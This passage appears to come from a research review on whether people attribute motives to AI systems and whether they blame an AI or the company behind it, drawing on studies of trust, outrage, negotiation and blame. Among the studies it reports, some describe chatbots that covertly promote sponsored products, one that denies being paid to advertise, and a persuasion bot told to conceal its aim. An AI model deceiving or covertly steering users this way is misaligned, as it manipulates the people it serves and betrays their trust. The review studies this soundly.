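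If people judged ChatGPT as they judge a human adviser, we would expect them to care about its motives as well as its knowledge, because a well-informed adviser may still want to mislead. The experiment can't show whether participants did, because it didn't measure what they thought ChatGPT was trying to achieve, and few people would suspect anyone of lying to them about the population of Colombia. People might also trust a reference book because it seems knowledgeable. This view predicts the link between intelligence and switching, but we would equally expect that link if participants saw ChatGPT only as a good source of facts.

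#### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked explicitly about intentions in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024, they assigned 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos, each under five minutes long, followed Dennett's three stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with agency and intentions of their own. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of forty mental capacities.

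The researchers sorted the capacities into three groups according to which ratings tended to rise and fall together:

| Group of capacities | After the companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

"Having intentions" fell into the emotional group, along with free will and self-awareness, while reasoning, remembering and knowing fell into the cognitive group. This is a problem for the view that people read models as they read people. People seem willing to accept that a language model reasons while placing intentions among the capacities it mostly lacks, but nobody would separate an employee's reasoning about how to report a fraud from the intention to report it. Perhaps people took "having intentions" to mean having purposes of one's own rather than carrying out someone else's.

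The results agree closely with those of Colombatto and colleagues, who also sampled Americans. On a scale from 0 to 100, Chen's participants as a whole rated the cognitive capacities at 60 and the emotional ones at about 13, while Colombatto's participants rated intelligence at 59 and experience at 11. The two studies used different lists of capacities, so the match is partly luck.

The companion video raised the emotional ratings by half a point, which left them near the bottom of the scale. Participants may also have been repeating what they had just heard. The researchers checked for this by leaving out five capacities that the video had mentioned, and the overall difference remained. But that difference is an average across the other 35 capacities, so we can't draw conclusions from it about intentions in particular.

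It also matters that the machine video did not lower the ratings. If people saw minds in language models by default and corrected themselves when they learned how the models work, an explanation of the mechanism should have had some effect. Perhaps the participants had already made the correction, or the emotional ratings were too low to fall much further.

Nine months later, the researchers repeated the study with 604 new participants, who rated ten of the capacities. The companion video had a similar effect. Across all participants, the average rating for the five emotional capacities (having intentions, free will, thoughts, beliefs and self-awareness) was 2.19, compared with 2.14 for the same five in the first study. The cognitive ratings fell from 5.58 to 5.22. So people did not become noticeably more willing to attribute intentions to models, even though models were improving quickly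 and more people were using them.

The new participants also answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictitious model called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75 per cent of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video made a difference only when Theta's explanation contradicted itself: those who had watched it then agreed with Theta in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 62 per cent for participants overall. A message that changes what people say about a model's mind may therefore do little to change how they use it, at least for looking up facts. (How people act when they have money at stake is another matter.)

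#### Whether using a model makes people see more of a mind

According to this view, talking to a model triggers mind-reading, so the ratings should rise with use. The evidence is mixed. Colombatto and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people attribute more mental capacities to ChatGPT after reading as few as three of its answers. In their own study, participants who did the quiz before the ratings gave higher consciousness ratings than those who did it afterwards (24 against 19), but the statistical evidence for the difference was weak. In Chen and colleagues' second study, working with Theta's answers did not change the emotional ratings, but it lowered the cognitive ratings of participants who had seen the companion or tool video. This isn't surprising, since half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves.

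However, these participants all read answers that the researchers had prepared in advance, rather than having a conversation. The closest thing to evidence about conversation is a correlation in the study by Colombatto and colleagues. People who used companion apps such as Replika more often rated ChatGPT as more conscious, by about 4.5 points for each step on an eight-step scale of frequency. Using ordinary chatbots or digital assistants made no detectable difference. This fits the third factor of Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, since people who want company are more likely to seek out a companion app. Alternatively, the apps may persuade people that AI is conscious, or people who already think so may be more likely to download them.

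### The same behaviour from a supposed human and a supposed AI

A better test of whether people read AI as they read people keeps the behaviour constant and changes only what people believe about its source. *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* (Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues, 2025) did this with a virtual character that looked at three objects in turn. Participants gave it a block if they thought it was asking for one rather than just looking around. In one half of the experiment they believed that its eye movements were recorded from a person, and in the other half that an AI had generated them. The analysis covered 125 people. The table shows how often they thought the character was asking.

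| What the character did | Supposed human | Supposed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Made eye contact and looked at one object twice | 97% | 98% |
| Made eye contact, looked at different objects | 77% | 77% |
| No eye contact, looked at one object twice | 61% | 60% |
| No eye contact, looked at different objects | 40% | 41% |

The character's behaviour changed the answers by more than 55 percentage points, while people's beliefs about the character changed them by less than two. The researchers conclude that people saw slightly more intent in the supposed human when the signals were ambiguous, but the evidence for this is weak, because they found no significant difference for any of the four kinds of behaviour taken separately.

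The participants' opinions of the character showed a different pattern. Before each half, they expected the supposed AI to be a worse communicator than the supposed human, less enjoyable and harder to interact with. After a few minutes of identical behaviour, they rated the two alike on all three. In a direct comparison, however, they slightly favoured the supposed human as the more natural, more pleasant and better communicator.

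This is probably the best evidence for the view so far, because it concerns how people interpreted particular acts rather than what they think AI can do. It still doesn't establish the view. The before-and-after ratings covered communication and enjoyment, not intentions. The decision to give a block did involve an intention, but a very simple one, and it leaves open why the character wanted the block. The character also had a human-like face and never produced a word, so it resembled a language model in little except that participants believed an AI was behind it.

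Schechtman got a different result with text. Participants had a written conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies, but some believed a person in the next room was writing them. Those participants showed many more of the behaviours people use to establish a relationship. The two findings are compatible because Schechtman's experiment measured how people behaved towards their partner, while the other measured how they interpreted it. Someone can understand what a chatbot is asking for and still see no point in getting to know it.

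### From a capacity to a motive

The main objection to this view is that most of its evidence doesn't concern motives. An observer needs an act to explain before she can attribute a motive, and Colombatto, Chen and their colleagues gave participants only a list of capacities to rate. People can agree that a model is able to have intentions without attributing a particular motive to it, just as they can agree that the employee who reported the fraud is capable of spite, as nearly everyone is, without concluding that she reported her colleague out of spite.

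The surveys also supplied the words, so a participant who has never wondered whether ChatGPT has intentions will still choose a number when asked. Heider and Simmel's first group had no such prompt but still wrote about quarrels and jealousy. To test whether people read language models in the same way, researchers would have to show participants something a model has done, ask what happened, and see whether the answers mention motives.

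The low ratings are also weak evidence against the view. Datteri (2025) points out in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that, in Dennett's framework, a person can ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot without thinking that they really exist. So someone who gives "having intentions" the lowest rating might still explain a chatbot's flattery by saying that it wanted to please her. Thellman and colleagues found in their review that studies of robots often disagree, partly because some rely on what people report and others on their behaviour or brain activity. A questionnaire may therefore miss cases where people ascribe motives without believing that they exist.

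The best reply to the objection comes from research that asks people to explain what a machine did. In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, De Graaf and Malle (2019) had people explain the behaviour of robots and humans in their own words. De Graaf and Malle then sorted the explanations using Malle's earlier distinction between reasons and mere causes in explanations of human behaviour. "Because it wanted to warn him" gives a reason, and "because its sensor was faulty" gives a cause. People used the same kinds of explanation for robots as for humans, including reasons that imply beliefs and desires, though they used some kinds at different rates.

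This answers much of the objection. The participants had a specific act to explain and no list of mental states to choose from, so if they mentioned a desire, they had come up with it themselves. The finding also suggests that people can make the same kind of inference about a machine as about a person, even when they think a given explanation is more likely for one than for the other.

The question "why did it do that?" is somewhat leading, since it invites reasons more than "what happened?" does. The argument must also extend from robots to language models, though the argument from conversation helps here. If people explain a robot's movements by what it wanted, they have at least as much encouragement to do so with a model that writes "I wanted to make sure you saw this". But a reason of this kind does not identify the motive. Someone who explains that a model emailed compliance "because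 it wanted to report the overcharging" has given a reason in de Graaf and Malle's sense, but has not said whether she thinks it did so for the customers, out of duty, or for something no employee would ever want.

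## The view that people see AI as having no motive of its own

On this view, people seldom suspect an AI system of acting for its own benefit or out of spite, because they take account of how its situation differs from a person's. Someone who suspects that a colleague reported a fraud to win a promotion has less reason to suspect a language model of this, since a model can't be promoted. It also has no rent to pay and has never lost a job to the person it reports.

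The view has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, people take the design stance. They explain what the system does by what its makers built it to do, and don't look for a motive in the system itself. In the weak version, people interpret an AI much as they would a person, but consider self-interest and malice very unlikely from the start. Only the strong version conflicts with the finding that people often explain what robots do by attributing beliefs and desires to them.

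### How a low prior changes the conclusion

Suppose that a shop refuses a customer a refund she is entitled to. In one version a clerk made the decision, and in the other a language model did. The customer considers three explanations: the clerk or model was trying to apply the rules and made a mistake, wanted to gain something, or wanted to hurt her. She thinks that someone who is trying to apply the rules wrongly refuses 5 per cent of valid claims, someone out for gain refuses 60 per cent, and someone malicious refuses 80 per cent. She uses these figures for the clerk and the model alike, and only her priors differ. (All the numbers are made up.)

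| Explanation | Clerk: before | Clerk: after the refusal | Model: before | Model: after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the rules, with a mistake | 80% | 24% | 98% | 79% |
| Own gain | 18% | 66% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Malice | 2% | 10% | 0.5% | 6% |

She concludes that the clerk probably acted out of self-interest and that the model probably made a mistake, although she reasoned the same way about both.

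Evidence can overcome a low prior. If the model wrongly refuses a second claim, and the customer treats the two refusals as independent, own gain becomes the most likely explanation, at 49 per cent. But she may have good reason not to treat them as independent, because faulty software tends to repeat the same mistake, and she would then learn little from the second refusal. She may think a model that keeps making mistakes in the shop's favour is only broken, even if she would think a clerk who did the same was crooked. People could therefore be slow to suspect an AI even without a low prior, because they expect its mistakes to repeat.

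Because the probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, people who consider gain and malice less likely for a model must consider some other explanation more likely. In the table, that explanation is an attempt to apply the rules, which resembles duty. It could also be a wish to help, or an explanation that involves no motive. These alternatives lead to different predictions about how people react when an AI does something good.

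### An AI that upholds the rules

Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* that because an AI isn't alive, people infer that it has no selfish motives. It has no desire for wealth, status or power and couldn't enjoy the proceeds of a fraud. They tested this idea with moral compliance, their term for upholding moral rules that somebody else has already set.

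In four of their five experiments, participants read about a company that wanted to behave ethically, for instance by keeping forced labour out of its supply chain. Either an executive or Evalu8, "a self-learning AI system", checked that it did. The descriptions gave both the same training and the same tasks. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to buy from the company. (In the third experiment, the score also includes whether they found the checker's actions appropriate.)

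| Experiment | Company | AI checks | Executive checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (259 people) | Athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| 2 (396 students) | Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| 2 | T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| 3 (299 people) | Bank | 5.24 | 4.21 |
| 4 (601 people) | Athletic shoes | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| 4 | Athletic shoes, checker once put profit first | 3.49 | 3.19 |

People preferred the company with the AI in every row, though in the fourth experiment the difference in each row, taken separately, was only marginally significant.

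#### What people thought of the checker's motives

The third experiment also measured ulterior motives, using three statements adapted from earlier work on people who show off brands. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the AI's ulterior motives at 3.02 on average and the executive's at 4.36. A mediation analysis, which estimates how far one difference between two groups can account for another, linked the better evaluations in the AI group to the lower motive ratings (indirect effect 0.28, 95 per cent interval 0.18 to 0.38). But participants evaluated the company before they rated the motives, so those who had just approved of the arrangement might have rated the checker's motives more kindly to match.

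Nyilasy and colleagues tested this view in their fourth experiment. They told half of the participants that the checker, whether AI or human, had earlier put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. If the AI's advantage came from seeming to have no ulterior motives, it should have disappeared once both checkers had a bad record. It hardly changed, at 0.30 points with the bad record and 0.32 without it.

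The bad record raised the AI's average motive rating from 2.89 to 4.84 and the executive's from 3.64 to 5.34, but it did not make them equal. The result is therefore less damaging than it looks. The gap that was supposed to explain the advantage was still there, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation is right. The researchers conclude that people have a deep-seated belief that humans are more prone to ulterior motives than AI.

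The same ratings are more of a problem for the strong version of the view, that an AI cannot have ulterior motives. People suspected an AI with a bad record of such motives more than they suspected an executive with no known record (4.84 against 3.64). Someone who thought an AI couldn't have such motives would not have changed their mind after reading one sentence about its past, unless they had the company's motives in mind. The change is easy to explain if people started out thinking such motives were unlikely but possible.

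Participants in these four experiments also read that executives' pay depended on the company's profits. The human checker was an executive and so stood to gain from overlooking problems, whereas Evalu8 would receive no bonus. The ratings may therefore reflect people's views of a person with an obvious conflict of interest more than their views of humans in general.

If people turn to AI because they distrust other people, they should do so most where they have the most reason for distrust. Nyilasy and colleagues cite Castelo's finding that people in places with more corruption lean towards using algorithms to allocate resources. Bigman, Yam and colleagues, in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, found a similar pattern when inequality was the threat. Their example is medicine, where algorithms are less likely than doctors to make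 biased decisions. Both results fit the view that people think AI is unlikely to have a motive of its own, but people might also prefer an algorithm because they expect it to be more accurate or efficient.

#### Applying rules and making them

In their fifth experiment, Nyilasy and colleagues dropped the executive and gave the human a name, Everett. They asked 302 Americans whether Everett or Evalu8 would produce more ethical outcomes at a clothing company, on a scale from 0 (Everett) to 100 (Evalu8). The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply labour standards the company had already adopted, and 34.5 when the job was to decide what the standards should be.

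People evidently thought an AI better suited to applying moral rules than to making them, but not better than a person at either. The average for applying rules is too close to 50 to show a preference in a sample of this size, and the average for making them clearly favours Everett. This fits poorly with the first four experiments, in which people preferred the company with the AI. Any of three changes could explain the difference. Participants here compared the two directly, they judged ethics instead of deciding whether to buy something, and Everett was not an executive whose pay depended on profits.

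Participants also explained their answers in their own words. In the rule-applying version, 35 per cent said that an AI has no self-serving motives and 33 per cent said that moral questions need a human. In the rule-making version, the figures were 18 and 52 per cent. The story mentioned that the company could make more money by relaxing its standards, so the idea of a selfish motive was not entirely the participants' own. But nobody had asked them to rate anyone's motives, so their answers are better evidence than the ratings in the third experiment. Still, about two-thirds of the people in the rule-applying version gave some other reason.

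#### When there is no clear rule

People suspected the executive more than the AI, although both had the same job of applying rules. This weakens the objection that people may stop suspecting the AI because a checker who only applies rules has little room for motives, rather than because it is an AI. The more serious worry is that people may reason differently about an AI when the right answer is unclear.

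*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes two experiments about an employee's refusal to help a colleague who has behaved selfishly towards others, an act that most people rate as neither good nor bad. In the first experiment, a manager called the refusal good or bad, and people accepted the verdict about equally whether the manager was human or an AI. In the second, two managers disagreed, and participants sided with the AI against the human only when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. The paper suggests that a human who approves may seem to endorse retaliation, while an AI that approves may seem more like it is applying a rule. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments did not measure what participants thought of either manager's motives. The null result in the first experiment also suggests that any such effect is small.

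### Less outrage at an algorithm

Hiring leaves more to discretion, and an unfair decision there invites suspicion of prejudice. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) bases its experiments on an algorithm that Amazon built to screen job applicants and then scrapped because it penalised women. In most versions, a fictitious firm called AeonTech hires almost no women as software engineers because either a human resources specialist or an algorithm called SigmaEvalu8 rates women's applications lower than men's.

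Participants said how far they agreed, from 0 to 100, that the specialist or the algorithm was sexist, was prejudiced, disliked women, and did not want to hire women for highly skilled jobs. The researchers averaged the four answers into a score for prejudiced motivation. These are the scores from the four experiments that used this story and compared an algorithm with a person:

| What else the experiment measured | Participants | Algorithm | Human specialist |
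|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | 230 | 54 | 72 |
| Moral outrage | 770 | 59 | 75 |
| Outrage at the company | 458 | 62 | 69 |
| Legal liability (men only) | 225 | 48 | 67 |

In the second of these experiments, outrage averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist. Once the researchers took the prejudice scores into account, no detectable difference remained. They also asked whether the algorithm or specialist had intended not to hire women. Participants saw less intention in the algorithm as well, but the difference in motive accounted for more than twice as much of the difference in outrage as the difference in intention did. The researchers had recruited more people because an initial sample of 240 had not shown a clear difference in outrage. Five other experiments, which covered discrimination by sex, race and age, all found less outrage at an algorithm, though the size of the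 difference varied widely.

In a separate study, 216 people explained in their own words why the discrimination had happened, and two coders judged whether each person had blamed data or prejudice. The results matched the ratings.

People did not rule out prejudice in the algorithm, however. Its scores are near the middle of the scale, far from what the strong version predicts. The wording of the statements may partly explain this. Someone could call an algorithm that marks women down sexist or prejudiced because of its effects, without thinking that it wants anything. Only the statements about disliking women and not wanting to hire them clearly require an attitude. The averages combine all four statements, so they may exaggerate how much motive people saw.

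#### What people know about the system

Bigman and colleagues also varied who had written the software. They told 783 people about another algorithm, CompNet, and a human, Mr Davie. On a scale from 1 to 7, prejudice scores averaged 5.10 for Mr Davie and 4.20 for CompNet when participants knew nothing about its programmers. CompNet's score rose to 5.05 when it came from a company known for treating women badly, and was 3.79 when it came from one founded by women and known for treating them well. Outrage followed the same order.

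We would expect this if people adjust their prior expectations to what they know about an algorithm's origins, but also if they were really judging the programmers. The researchers mention a third possibility, that a bad opinion of the company influenced all the other judgments.

Ignorance of AI may not explain why people are less outraged by bias from an algorithm than from a human. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, the difference in outrage was larger for those who said they knew more about AI. They may have better understood how an algorithm can pick up bias from past decisions without anyone wishing women ill. The researchers couldn't check this because they did not ask about prejudice in this experiment.

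### Less credit for good treatment

People who consider an AI unlikely to be selfish should think better of it when it treats them well. A generous discount from a human salesperson may be bait, but a customer who thinks an AI has nothing to gain can rule that out when the AI offers the same discount. She should therefore be at least as grateful to the AI as to the salesperson.

Evidence suggests that people don't read motives into AI as they do into one another. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023), in *Bad News?*, compared offers from AI and human agents that were either better or worse than the customer expected. When the offer was worse, customers were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI. When it was better, they responded more positively to a human. In a press release by Stone (2022), Garvey explains that consumers typically don't believe that selfishness or kindness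 drives an AI agent's behaviour. On this account, they don't resent an AI's worse offer as greedy or reward its better offer as generous.

Neither a general liking for AI nor a general dislike can explain both results, because liking would have helped the AI with good offers too, and dislike would have hurt it with bad ones. Perceived motives can explain both, provided that people think an AI is as unlikely to be kind as to be selfish. They must then shift most of the probability they take away from gain and malice to duty or to an explanation without a motive, rather than to a wish to help.

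Bigman and colleagues found much the same when they asked 211 people to compare a company that used an algorithm to rate job applicants with one that used a human. When both rated women lower than men, participants judged the company with the algorithm less harshly (54 against 60 out of 100). When both rated women higher, which put the companies among the best in the industry for gender equality, participants praised the company with the algorithm less (42 against 51). But they also judged it more negatively (28 against 20), which the researchers had not predicted. Seeing no motive in an algorithm would explain the weaker praise but not the stronger disapproval. Some participants may have just disliked software screening people. In another of their experiments, people were already angrier at a company for using an algorithm before they learned that it discriminated.

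Garvey told the University of Kentucky in *AI bot vs live agent* that he started the research because he wondered whether people have a "blind spot" when they negotiate with an AI. He thought people might accept an offer from an AI that they would refuse from a human. A company could exploit this by having an AI deliver its bad offers, and a customer who sees no greed in the AI may forget to look for it in the company.

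### Reason and feeling

People may doubt that an AI has motives because they think it decides without emotion. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports three experiments on this belief. In one, 100 people completed the sentence "I think that a typical person (AI) will make decisions largely based on ____" on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average was 8.35 for an AI and 4.33 for a person. Another 101 people rated reason and feeling separately, so they could say that someone relies on both. They still thought an AI relies far more on reason and a person somewhat more on feeling.

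In the last experiment, 626 people played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a dollar and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Every participant received an offer of 10 cents. 37.5 per cent accepted it when they thought another participant had made it, compared with 49.2 per cent when they thought it came from "a recently developed AI". Afterwards, participants again rated the AI as more guided by reason than the person.

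The researchers think that people respond to a rational opponent by becoming more rational themselves. They acknowledge that participants may instead have expected an AI to care less about fairness, or may have formed their view of the AI only after accepting or refusing. People may also refuse a mean offer partly to punish the proposer for being mean, and fewer may have felt that urge with an AI. That would fit the low prior well. But just over half the participants refused the AI's offer, giving up 10 cents to deprive an AI of 90. The researchers suggest that some people object to an unequal split whoever proposes it.

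Someone can believe that an AI decides by reason and still believe that it has a motive. A player who wanted as much money as possible, and expected the other to accept, would rationally offer 10 cents. The researchers point out that in a prisoner's dilemma the same belief could lead people to expect an AI to defect. If people think of AI in this way, they should consider self-interest more likely for an AI. The belief counts more clearly against motives that depend on feeling, such as revenge, so it supports a low prior for malice but leaves the prior for self-interest open.

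*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examines what people consider socially appropriate when machines and humans divide resources. Participants considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than one from a human, which is hard to reconcile with people's greater willingness to accept machine offers in the ultimatum game. (People might think it fine to turn a machine down because nobody's feelings get hurt, and still accept the offer when their own money is at stake.) The researchers say the results are consistent with people now seeing both a cognitive and an emotional side to machines' offers. If that is right, the idea that people see AI as purely rational may not hold for language models.

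### From "an AI" to a language model

Very little of the evidence for this view concerns language models. Nyilasy and colleagues described Evalu8 only as a self-learning AI system, and Bigman and colleagues wrote about algorithms that screen job applications. Garvey and colleagues studied AI sales agents, including humanlike service robots. The partner in the ultimatum game was an unspecified AI. Only the research on social norms for dividing resources was designed to study language models. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) warn that work on customers' responses to automated agents mixes robots, chatbots and algorithms, which makes it hard to draw conclusions across studies.

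An algorithm that hands out stars gives people little reason to think of a person, whereas a language model can apologise for a refusal and explain that it wanted to be fair. This could bring back the suspicion that, on this view, people don't feel towards AI. Garvey and colleagues found that people see stronger intentions behind an offer when the AI seems more human. They therefore give it more credit for a good offer, but the American Marketing Association's *Strategies for Leveraging AI in the Customer Experience* warns that making an AI humanlike can arouse suspicion when it brings unexpectedly bad news.

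Bigman and colleagues tested the idea on 737 people by changing only how they described an algorithm called SigmaEvalu8. One description called it a tool that computes information, and the other said it was just like a human being and developed its own tastes and opinions from past applications. The humanlike description raised the average prejudice score from 46 to 60, still below the 67 to 75 that human specialists received in the other experiments. Outrage was 52 for both descriptions. The researchers suggest that people see more prejudice in a humanlike algorithm but also trust and forgive it more, and that these effects cancelled out.

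This result gives the view some support, since even an algorithm explicitly described as humanlike attracted less suspicion than a person. But the description wasn't very convincing. Participants rated the humanlike version at only 40 out of 100 for resemblance to a human and at 67 for resemblance to a machine. Talking with a language model might well give a stronger impression of human likeness than reading a paragraph that says an algorithm has tastes.

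### Impartiality and duty

Most of these studies asked about bad motives. Nyilasy and colleagues measured ulterior motives and Bigman and colleagues measured prejudice, so a low score on either measure doesn't show whether people saw a good motive or none. A judge who can't be bribed has no ulterior motive, yet we would normally say that she wants to do her duty. People who call an AI impartial could mean that it is like this judge, or that it is like a set of scales, which treats everyone equally without trying to.

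The two readings imply different judgments of an AI's character. In the whistleblowing studies, people who saw a sense of duty in Dr Bauer also tended to think well of him. If they see the same in Evalu8, they should admire it too. If they see it as an instrument with no motive, they should no more admire its honesty than that of a set of scales. People did prefer the companies that used Evalu8, but that could be because they thought it conscientious or because they thought it reliable.

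The finding that people give an AI less credit for a good offer concerns the motive of helping more than duty, because a generous discount is a kindness that a salesperson doesn't owe a customer. It therefore supports the scales less than it might seem to. A better test would be to have an AI keep to a rule even when this harms the company that runs it, and ask people whether the AI wanted to do the right thing.

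*Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) gives some reason to doubt that people see AI as having no motive of its own. Across nine studies of AI systems, including a chess program and a virtual assistant, people judged a system to be warmer if it pursued interests that matched human interests. This suggests that people care what an AI system is working towards, even when they don't suspect it of wanting money or revenge. It doesn't prove that they ascribe a motive to the system, because they might call it warm simply for being useful.

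## The view that the motive belongs to the company or is a manner of speaking

Someone who complains that a chatbot "wants to sell me running shoes" may not believe that the chatbot wants anything. She could mean that a shoe company has paid for the recommendation, in which case the motive is real but belongs to the company. She could also be pretending, as people do when they talk about the crocodile in a puppet show, or speaking out of habit, like someone who thanks a cash machine.

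Both ideas appear when people talk about responsibility. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked chatbot users whether chatbots are responsible for what they do. About 31 per cent of the answers pointed to the humans behind the AI, and about 30 per cent described the AI as a machine without consciousness that only simulates human responses.

### Looking through the model to its owner

When a call-centre worker reads out an offer of an extended warranty, few customers wonder why he wants them to buy it. They know that his employer wrote the script and makes money from the sale. People may treat a language model the same way and attribute any motive they see in its answers to whoever built it, runs it or pays for what it recommends.

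Interviews suggest that this way of thinking comes easily. *Reflection of Its Creators* (Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. When discussing ethics, both groups talked mainly about AI as something that people make and use. Fourteen of the 25 members of the public said they had little or no knowledge of AI, so the view wasn't limited to experts. But the published interview questions cover trust, worries, hopes and the meaning of "ethical AI", and none is about why a particular system did a particular thing. Saying that people make AI also doesn't rule out that it has motives, just as employees trained by a firm still have motives of their own.

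#### Persuasion knowledge

In marketing research, Friestad and Wright (1994) proposed in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that people learn over their lives how persuasion works, and use this knowledge, along with what they know about the topic and the persuader, to deal with attempts to influence them. Once a customer recognises something as a sales tactic, its meaning changes for her. For example, she sees a compliment on her taste as a way of getting her to buy the coat rather than as friendliness.

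In this theory, the persuader is whoever the customer believes is responsible for designing the attempt, which may be the company rather than the person she is talking to. She therefore has to work out both that someone is trying to persuade her and who it is. Studies of sponsored chatbots have shown much more about whether people recognize the attempt than about who they think is behind it.

Many people don't notice a motive that they could attribute to the company. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book using a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With a search engine that listed these near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot told to promote them, 61.2 per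 cent did, yet only 22.3 per cent of this group said they had noticed any bias. Warning people and labelling the books "Sponsored" reduced the share choosing them only to 55.5 per cent, which was not a significant change.

Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they chose again after learning which books were sponsored. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points when the chatbot had tried to persuade them, by 3.2 points when it had only put sponsored books first and described them neutrally, and by an insignificant 1.2 points with the search engine. The differences are small, but people may resent commercial influence more when it comes through a conversation. The questions about bias concerned which books the system had favoured, so we can't tell from the answers whether people felt let down by the chatbot or by the shop.

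#### Whom users suspect

In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 people used a chatbot for tasks such as writing and planning, and for 119 of them it worked products into its answers. Most of the 119 noticed the products, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One person assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy.

Among those who did become suspicious, one said the chatbot "Absolutely was instructed to advertise to me", which implies that somebody gave the instruction. Another dismissed it as "corpo". A third asked whether it was a "spokesbot" for a brand it kept mentioning, and a fourth complained that "It LIED to me" after the chatbot denied being paid to advertise.

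The participant in the last complaint, who felt lied to, might have thought that the chatbot intended to mislead him and that a company wanted the money. His complaint therefore doesn't show that he read a motive into the chatbot, although it looks like the strongest evidence that people suspect the model itself, because lying requires an intention to mislead. People separate intention from motive in the same way with a human spokesman, although they also assume that he wants his fee. About 18 participants raised the advertising with the chatbot itself, while only a handful clicked on the link that explained it. They didn't necessarily blame the chatbot, since people also complain to shop assistants about the shop's prices.

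*How Sponsored Content Affects Consumer Decisions in AI-Powered Retail*, a study by the German market research institute NIM, found that shoppers considered an AI sales assistant less trustworthy once it gave sponsored recommendations. So they did direct some of their distrust at the assistant, but this doesn't show that they read a motive into it, since people can also distrust a brochure.

People who attribute the motive to a company rather than to the model don't all have the same company in mind. Some users of Microsoft's Copilot interviewed for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) treated it as a sophisticated search engine and wondered whether websites had paid to appear in its answers. They suspected the advertisers at least as much as Microsoft. One of the 48 people surveyed for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) wanted to know "who's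 responsible" for false advertising by an AI. OpenAI is introducing advertisements in ChatGPT and has said that they will not alter its replies, according to AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* reports that many users nevertheless believe they have already seen paid placements in its answers, so they evidently suspect OpenAI, whatever they think of ChatGPT.

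#### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Persuasion knowledge should matter most when people learn something new about the persuader. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 1,500 adults in the UK. Each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a government policy on behalf of "a campaign promoting this policy". One group saw no label, another saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw that label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

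| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. The instructions cut the chatbot's influence by about half. Compared with people who saw only the label, those who read the instructions found the conversation more manipulative and felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign.

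People seem to suspect both the chatbot and the campaign behind it. The penalties concern the campaign, which fits the view that people attribute the motive to whoever is behind the chatbot. The drop in warmth could mean that people also held something against the chatbot, or only that they disliked the experience. Average anger was low, staying below 2 on a seven-point scale in all three groups. The result also doesn't show whether people treat a chatbot differently from a human canvasser, because someone who read a canvasser's secret instructions would presumably become wary of both him and his employer.

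### How blame moves between an AI and its company

If people blame the company rather than the AI because they see nothing in the AI to blame, they should do so less when the AI seems to have more of a mind. Research on robots suggests this. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an earlier finding that people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for failing at a task.

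Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, examined whether people who blame an AI more blame the company less. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about wrongs based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and then divided the responsibility among four parties. On average they assigned 40 per cent to the programmer, 35 to the company, 17 to the government and 8 to the AI. For each point higher that people rated the AI's mind on a seven-point scale, they assigned the AI 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company 3.0 points less.

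The other two studies varied how human the AI seemed. In the second, some participants read about an AI that distributed vaccines or censored news, and were told that it was a tall thirty-year-old who had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. They then rated separately how much each party was at fault. The third study used an AI that had shown violent videos to a small child. Some participants read that it was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar. They again divided 100 per cent among the parties, which this time included the company's AI management team as a fifth.

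| Party | Fault (1–7), human-like AI | Fault (1–7), plain AI | Share of 100%, human-like AI | Share of 100%, plain AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
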